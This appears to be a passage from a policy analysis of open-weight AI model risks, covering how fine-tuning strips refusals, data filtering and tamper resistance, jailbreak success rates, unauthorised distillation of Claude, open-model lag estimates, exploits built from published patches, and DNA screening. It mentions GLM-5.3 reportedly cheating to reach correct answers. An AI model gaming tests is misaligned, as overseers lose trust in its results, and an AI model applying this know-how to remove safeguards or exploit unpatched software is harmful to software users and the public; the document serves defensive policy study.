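If the author's figures are right, people have downloaded each altered model about 3,700 times on average. Sharing on this scale makes the cost of removing a safeguard almost irrelevant to most users. If one person spends $2,000 removing it and 1,000 others download the result, that is $2 per download. A safeguard on an open model therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share, which is much harder than stopping a typical attacker.

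### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had, so a developer can guard against misuse by deleting dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly.

The researchers first searched the training documents for suspicious keywords. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two of these keywords, a little over 8% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

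The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attacker, they fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on selected text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

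Filtered models could still answer a question well when it came with a summary of a paper that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper gains less from the model, which makes this weakness less serious. But an AI agent that searches the web can find papers for its user.

The 10,000 steps are also less of an obstacle than they sound. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable text and the skill to train a model could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. The paper's own experiments used specialised models that learn patterns in proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predictions about viruses, and the effect grew with the size of the model. Restoring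 the lost performance by training on the missing proteins cost about $80, even for the largest model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, go further and question whether filtering itself caused the resistance. A model's numbers can be rewritten so that its answers stay exactly the same but further training becomes faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues used little compute to change the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in a way that speeds up training. They then briefly trained it and the unfiltered model on the same biology questions, and both reached about 69% on those questions. The opposite change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

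The results don't fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance. On new questions, the filtered model scored 45% without the change and 54% with it, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, so the change closed a little over half the gap. The comparison also rests on three short runs per model. It is safer to conclude that a slow recovery in one test can't prove that a model is hard to alter, since a developer could produce a slow recovery without removing any knowledge.

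Other work supports the narrower claim that filtering training data is harder to undo than "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), undoing the most effective filter took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method.

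*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, reversing the safeguard might cost one or two thousand dollars, which would discourage a curious teenager but probably not a criminal group.

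How well data filtering works also depends on how thorough it is and what it targets. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. Filtering is more fundamentally limited in cybersecurity, because attacks depend largely on general reasoning and programming ability, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Deleting examples of malicious code leaves both abilities intact, and deleting all code would ruin the product.

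Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise when somebody is using it for harm.

A developer may be able to confine dangerous knowledge to parameters that can be deleted before the model is published. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this approach and notes that accurately labelling enough training data is a major difficulty for ordinary filtering. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run could produce two models, a public one without the dangerous knowledge and a complete one for vetted users.

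### Training that resists later alteration

Developers have also tried to make a finished model resist harmful training. Some simulate an attacker's changes during training and teach the model to stay safe despite them. Others scramble the internal activations that dangerous subjects produce, so that an attacker has less to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the scrambling method alongside filtering. Scrambling prevented models from using dangerous information in a supplied document, which filtering could not do, but it quickly failed under further training, even on harmless text. Models with both safeguards generally resisted attacks better than models with only one, although no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

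New methods for making models resist harmful training have often done better in their inventors' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim their methods withstand thousands of examples of harmful training, but independent testers have defeated the best methods in at most several hundred training steps. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

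Shared tests could make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a toolkit that its developers used to test 21 open models against nine kinds of alteration. Its value will depend on adding new attacks, since a defence that withstands the known ones may fail against others. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal take much more training. For now it takes little, and a developer shouldn't count on tamper resistance when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish.

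### Testing a deliberately worsened version

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can at least test what the model does without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

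OpenAI's researchers first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its abilities. They then trained two versions that they never released, one to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other to be as good as possible at hacking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the High threshold. The hacking version barely improved, scored below o3, and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached High.

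OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the open models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The results don't set a firm upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, used simple software for running agents, and did not try to restore the knowledge they had filtered out. Better tools appear every year and can make an old model more capable after its developer has lost control of it. A cautious developer should therefore want a wide margin between the test result and the threshold.

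Of these measures, this kind of test is still the most useful for deciding whether to publish a model, because it doesn't assume that any safeguard will last. It is also rare. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported running harmful training tests before release.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still act on them. The developer might start with a hosted version, then let vetted researchers examine the weights, and publish them only if they find nothing alarming. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, followed a similar path with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the company offered wider access through an interface, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations.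 This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI.

Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer is willing to stop before releasing the weights. If it has already announced a date for the weights, the earlier stages may improve the documentation without affecting the decision to release. A hosted trial can also miss the most dangerous users, who have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody monitors.

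Some researchers have proposed a compromise in which users run most of the model and the developer keeps a small part on its servers, so that it could cut off access. But the parts must communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues say it isn't yet well understood how large that part would need to be.

Withholding a model's weights is the only option that keeps the safeguards of a hosted service in place, provided that nobody steals the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend it for models that cross a "red line", such as giving serious help with biological weapons. Models that are risky but don't cross a red line would get a staged or restricted release, and only models whose altered versions also pose an acceptable risk would go straight to the public. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous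 at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because it has fewer safeguards to prevent harm. This is a notable concession, since the paper comes partly from a company that publishes its weights, but the framework leaves the developer to judge which category a model belongs in.

### What hosting platforms and cloud companies can do

Most people get open models from a few large websites, so these sites can make versions with their safeguards removed harder to find. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the largest, can struggle to identify and remove models that break its rules. It hosts a huge number of models, and testing each one properly takes time and computing power. Researchers have developed ways to trace an altered model back to its original using only the weights, which could help a site decide which models to test first.

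Removing the software that people use to alter models is harder to justify. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the program in the Financial Times test, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that has educational value and benefits security research, even if the code could be misused. Software that alters models can serve research as well as misuse, since OpenAI had to turn off its own model's refusals to test the model.

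Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because few people can run them at home. A company that offers a ready-to-use copy of Kimi K3 can filter requests, check customers and close accounts, much as the original developer would. *Guardrails Under Test* therefore calls for legal obligations on these companies as well as on developers. Such obligations would restore a large part of the control that is lost when a model is published, at least over customers who don't own the hardware to run it.

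A cloud company that only rents out machines sees less of what its customers do. It knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it may not know which model they run, and reading their data would break the promise of privacy that attracts customers. Checks on customers don't stop an attacker who hijacks somebody else's machines, as the group UNC6508 did. People can also run smaller models on their own computers, where a cloud company can't check on them.

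### What the makers of leading open models publish

There is much less public information about misuse testing for open models than for the hosted ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open models don't mention tests of altered versions.

Among the Chinese developers, Z.AI has set out the most explicit approach, in a framework it co-wrote with the research organisation Concordia AI. Under the framework, testing maliciously altered versions of a model is a necessary step before releasing it. But the framework's account of the GLM-5.3 release gives only the order of the steps and no test results, so readers can't tell how close the model came to a limit.

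*Guardrails Under Test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the hosted version of Kimi K3. On average, it completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The tested version still had its original safety training, and *Guardrails Under Test* adds that nobody outside Moonshot knows how the model behaves once someone removes its remaining safeguards.

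*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), an outside test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One of the jailbreaks had been public since the previous model. The test used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added filters, but it can't add them to copies people have already downloaded.

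The terrorism pilot included models from the French company Mistral and from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. It used only one question per conversation, so it provides little evidence of what any of these models could do after harmful training. Developers could make a much better case for their releases by publishing the results of tests done after such training, along with the budget and skill of the simulated attacker.

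### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let people study a model without asking its developer. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters, and outside researchers can use the same access to check a company's safety claims. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 made it possible to do independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Much of the evidence about data filtering exists because O'Brien and colleagues published their models and their critics could test them.

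Open models also help defenders. A hospital's security team can run one on its own machines during an attack, adapt it to its own software and keep working if a provider's filter blocks the investigation. The team doesn't need approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both turned away or delayed legitimate users. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI that can attack systems, so they can find weaknesses before criminals do. But they want to keep such agents in audited test environments, so their argument supports giving defenders capable tools more than it supports releasing those tools to everyone.

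A local model protects privacy better than any data-retention contract, because no outside party needs to see the data. It also works without a reliable internet connection.

The strongest argument for open weights may be political. An order like the one against Fable 5 would not affect people running an open model on their own machines. Open weights let a country run AI under its own laws. They also keep a handful of companies from deciding alone who can use the technology, setting its price or quietly changing how it behaves.

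Some of these benefits don't require developers to publish their most capable models immediately. Vetted researchers can study weights under supervision, though a developer might exclude its critics. A hospital can often summarise records with a much less capable model. But privacy and independence require having a copy of the model, so people who rely on open models for those reasons lose the most when a developer withholds one. Their loss is a good reason to restrict a model only if the worst version someone could make of it is clearly dangerous.

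### Should only marginal risk count?

Supporters of open release often argue that a developer should answer only for marginal risk, the risk its model adds beyond that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes the best-known case for this approach. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its steps: specify the threat, examine existing risk and defences, show what risk the model adds, assess how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties.

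The approach rightly prevents people from blaming open models for things a search engine can do. It also requires a fair comparison with hosted models, whose safeguards can fail. If anyone can jailbreak the hosted DeepSeek-V4-Pro in minutes, publishing its weights gives attackers less than publishing the weights of a well-guarded model would, although they still gain a copy that nobody can monitor or repair.

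But marginal risks that look small one release at a time can add up to a large danger that no single developer takes responsibility for. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on a marginal comparison to justify releasing gpt-oss, warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Expectations about competitors make the problem worse. Suppose two companies each have an unpublished model that could help novices make a weapon. If each expects the other to publish soon, each can claim that its own release adds no marginal risk. Both then publish for that reason, and the dangerous ability becomes public.

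Absolute risk alone is a poor guide as well, because withholding a model protects almost nobody once an equally dangerous one is available everywhere. A better rule would also consider how much risk the release adds. A developer would withhold a model if harmful training could push it past a fixed danger threshold, unless people can already download an equivalent. The developer would have to show that the existing model is just as dangerous after the same training, and a competitor's plan to release one wouldn't count.

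## How long do restrictions delay harm, and what can be done in that time?

Keeping a model's weights private delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own, to selected organisations that defend important software. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of an open-weight Chinese model, concluded that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The time between a capability's first appearance at a few developers and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer. Its value depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do before it ends.

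### How a capability spreads

The simplest route is an open release. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company's staged release delayed the weights by only two weeks.

Training a model to a given level also takes less computing power over time, so more developers can do it. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show that DeepSeek-V3, an open model released 21 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needed less than one-sixth of the computing power to train. Running a model at a given level also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a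 year or less.

Theft could end the delay immediately, because the thief gets the newest model with its full capabilities. Zhuo and colleagues warn that even models with restricted access can leak. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, when someone posted its weights online about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. The new model isn't an exact copy, but it may have many of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

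### The distillation campaigns against Claude

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
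| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to Anthropic, the operators collected the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, and Alibaba used it to train three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot instead forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as output from its Kimi model. It also kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

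Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. Outsiders can't check these attributions against its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Dividing the traffic among the companies also takes judgement, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the companies gained, or how good their models would have been without them. Anthropic's research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by filtering out dangerous answers.

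Safeguards can still make copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy the restricted Mythos models. Restricting access therefore seems to hinder distillation, but a competitor can still copy the strongest of any company's poorly guarded models.

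### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of the lag count the months between the release of an open model and the releases of hosted models that performed similarly. Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 covers general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October) cover hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, looked at both general ability and hacking.

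| Measured by | Open model | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best one available each day from January to May 2026 | A combined score from many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
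| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's combined score for hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month estimate uses a lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up when the scores leave at least a 5% chance that it is the better one. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Applying that estimate to Epoch's four-month figure would make the lag nearly eight months.

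AISI's tests have the opposite weakness, because AISI didn't tune the open models for its tasks and so probably underestimated them slightly. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that the gap in hacking has narrowed. Barry's figure is longer, but he used a different measure, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

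Some skills can also spread faster than an average suggests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a test on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3, an open model, built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3 thus nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. On Barry's index, however, GLM-5.3 is only level with the best hosted models of early 2026, which came out before Mythos Preview.

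The security firm Irregular found a longer lag. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular first saw similar progress in a hosted model with GPT-5.2, released about eight months earlier. A browser maker should probably plan for the shorter lag, since the Chrome test is closest to the attacks it faces.

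### What the delay is worth

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued for adaptation buffers in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new capability needs enormous resources, but others can soon reach it with far fewer. Stopping them permanently would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and research, so Toner prefers to treat any head start as temporary and use it to prepare.

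*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, describes how people can prepare for harmful use of a capability that has already spread. They can discourage that use, block its effects or limit the damage afterwards. For example, police can prosecute a fraudster who writes convincing invoices with AI, a company can require a second person to approve payments, and a bank can return the money, whichever model the fraudster used.

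An invented example shows how the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose that 10,000 computer systems contain flaws that only a restricted model can find, and that an open model will be able to find them after *L* months. Defenders need *f* months to find the flaws and publish fixes. After that, owners update a share *s* of the remaining systems each month. When the open model arrives:

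**share of systems still exposed = (1 − *s*)^(*L* − *f*)**

If the fixes take longer than the lag, every system is still exposed.

| Situation | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes after 2 months; owners update half of the remaining systems each month | 2,500 | 310 |
| Fixes after 2 months; owners update 10% each month | 8,100 | 5,900 |
| Fixes after 5 months; owners update half each month | 10,000 | 2,500 |

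When some owners are slow to update, delaying harm by three more months protects about 2,200 additional systems. Persuading those owners to update as fast as the others would protect 5,600 within the original four months. A longer delay helps most when fixes would otherwise come too late.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early access to Mythos Preview, is the best real-world test of the argument so far. Fasano and colleagues say that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until a maintainer fixes it and they install the update.

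Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence of actual repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to the model. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out false findings. An organisation without skilled security staff might get far less from the same access.

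Defenders may need early access to each new generation of models, because each may find flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* therefore seems too optimistic in arguing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. They can then exploit the flaw until users receive the update, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned 8 of them into working exploits.

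Open models can now also turn published security fixes into exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days.

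An ordinary criminal might not have been able to repeat this for $1,000, because Ament and colleagues had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. Their attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. They spent about as much on Chrome without success.

The experiments still change what a buffer must achieve. Early access may give software makers months to find flaws in their products, but once capable open models exist, those makers may have only a day or two to deliver each fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow.

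### Checks on synthetic DNA

The measured lags in hacking can't show how long a buffer in biology would last. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, which is some reason for concern. But anyone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA, and a check on that order works whether the buyer got advice from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook.

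Suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily. Under a US framework from 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

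Voluntary screening protects less than its market coverage suggests. If suppliers with 80% of the market screened their orders, they would stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because attackers can order from suppliers that don't screen.

AI can also weaken screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They worked with the software's makers on an update before publishing. The updated tools caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

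The researchers could improve the software quickly because they needed only a few organisations to cooperate. Getting every supplier to screen would require laws in many countries, which would take much longer than four or seven months. Governments therefore need to start on them well before a model with dangerous biological abilities appears.

### Is the buffer too short, and who benefits from it?

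Some people think time has run out for cyber defence, or nearly has. After the release of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, the programmer jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak "are running out of time". In this view, AI can find and fix the flaws fast enough, and the hard part is getting the fixes installed. Kumari gives the example of Anthropic's researchers, who had GLM-5.3-Flash build an exploit from known Chrome flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. People who install updates promptly have much less to fear from such an attack.

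Nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and a month is little time for someone to plan an attack and for investigators to discover and trace it. Glasswing's repairs may also have prevented some attacks.

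Defenders outside the programmes benefit from fixes to widely used software such as Firefox, but early access doesn't help them if nobody uses it to examine their own niche systems. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to make attacks on such systems profitable. Programmes could help by admitting firms that maintain software for hospitals or water companies, and by paying for staff to install the fixes.

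Outsiders can also defend themselves with open models once those catch up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, while most hospitals depend on suppliers and can't easily switch off equipment to update it.

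### When a short delay is worth having anyway

For rare but very severe harms, a delay has value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose that once anyone can download a model, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses it in an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Withholding the model for four months prevents about 3,300 expected deaths, and withholding it for seven months prevents about 5,800.

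Preparation would soon prevent more deaths than the four-month delay. If better screening and faster vaccine production halved the yearly risk, they would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year and exceed the delay's total after eight months. These figures are invented, and they depend on the model adding this much risk and attackers having no good substitute.

A few months' delay is especially valuable against biological weapons, even though it is probably too short to finish building defences. The first attack may cause a pandemic, so the defences have to be in place beforehand, whereas banks can adjust their checks after the first cases of a new fraud.
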